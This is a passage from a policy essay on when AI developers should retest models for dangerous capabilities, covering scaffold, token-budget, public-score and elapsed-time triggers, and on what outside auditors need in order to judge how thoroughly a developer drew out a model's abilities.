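| A new scaffold | Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, from 31 to 54 percent with Poetiq's scaffold | 35 releases of Qwen Code would have caused 35 retests, with no significant trend to find |
| A larger budget | The 8 percent of AISI's hacking tasks that agents solved only with more than 10 million tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with better memory while its output fell to a sixth |
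| A public score above the tested one | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, 62 percent in public against 33 in a simple agent | Secret scaffolds, and false alarms when the tasks get easier |
| Elapsed time | GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, from 2.7 to 28.3 percent within ten months | Claude Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench came to light in about a week |

A new scaffold is a poor trigger by itself, because people publish scaffolds constantly and most add little. A trigger that covered only newly released software would also have missed the Opus 4.5 case, because Claude Code was already on the market when someone tried it on a different test.

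A public score is a better signal because it shows that a scaffold has helped. A developer would run a few public benchmarks in the same scaffold it uses for its dangerous-capability tests. If an outsider later beat one of those scores by, say, 10 points, the developer would rerun its private tests with the outsider's scaffold. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, two equally good scaffolds rarely differ by that much through luck.

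The comparison has to use the same tasks and grading. Otherwise a cleaned-up set of tasks, like the one that doubled GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench, would cause a false alarm. Leaked answers can also cause one. A developer can rule out both causes by checking the tasks and reading some transcripts, which takes much less work than a full evaluation.

This trigger works only if success on public tasks is evidence of dangerous capabilities. Bug fixing and command-line jobs use many of the same skills as hacking. Doing well at them is weaker evidence that a scaffold will be good at planning laboratory work, so biology needs its own public test with harmless tasks.

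Token budgets are easier to monitor when a model is offered through an interface, because the developer can see in its own records how many tokens customers use on a task. The developer could retest when a noticeable group of users exceeds four times the budget it tested. In AISI's illustrative example, quadrupling the budget adds about 11 points. A price cut should also prompt a retest, because if the price per token falls by three quarters, an attacker with the same money can buy four times as many tokens.

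Elapsed time is a good backstop because it is the only one of the four triggers that doesn't require anybody to notice anything. But if someone finds a gain one week after a report, a schedule of three to six months means waiting another 12 to 25 weeks for the next one. That report will also miss improvements that builders keep secret unless the developer's own team has learned enough in the meantime to find them independently.

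The most workable arrangement is probably a public-score trigger and a budget trigger, with a retest after six months if neither has been met. Any of the three could prompt a light retest instead of a full evaluation. A framework document on METR's website (2025) provides for both "lighter-touch and full evaluations", each with set trigger points during development and deployment. At AISI's prices, a light retest with one new scaffold would cost a few thousand dollars, and the developer could stop there if the score hardly changed.

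The developer should also decide in advance what it will do if the score rises. For a model it serves through an interface, it could lower the token limits, restrict risky uses to approved customers or withdraw the model. If it waits for the result to decide, it will do so under pressure from customers who already depend on the model.

### What an auditor needs besides access

Outside auditors could check whether a developer's tests were good enough, and several proposals would require such audits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that federal law require leading developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules also includes third-party audits. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's list of obligations is "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For instance, auditors can't pass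 or fail a developer's elicitation until there is an agreed standard for good elicitation.

Companies have also promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful. An auditor with access can rerun the tests and confirm that the developer honestly reported a score of 30 percent, but the same tests don't rule out a score of 60 percent with a different scaffold.

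Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench with the CORE-Agent scaffold. An auditor with full access to that scaffold could have inspected every line of code and every run, and found the result correct. But the auditor would have had to try another scaffold to learn that the model scored 36 points higher with Claude Code.

Anthropic promises an outside review when a Risk Report covers its most capable models and leaves out important information, but it doesn't promise the reviewers access to the model. They receive the full report and judge its reasoning, and Anthropic expects to answer their questions. Anthropic's roughly annual compliance review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass if it followed its procedures but tested a model with a poor scaffold. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators on deeper tests "when available and feasible".

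To judge the elicitation, an auditor needs permission to build scaffolds and change the budget, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the full transcripts, and the developer's record of changes that didn't help. If that record is short, the team may have given up early. The auditor also needs time. METR had ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before it sent its draft report. That is enough time to find obvious faults but not to repeat months of scaffold development.

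An auditor could also test the developer's team directly. The auditor would choose an older model for which outsiders have built an excellent scaffold, give the model to team members who haven't seen that scaffold, and compare their best score after four weeks with the public record. If the record were 62 percent and the team reached 60, there would be good reason to trust its work on similar tasks. If the team reached only 33, its failure to draw out a dangerous ability from a new model would be weak evidence that the ability isn't there.
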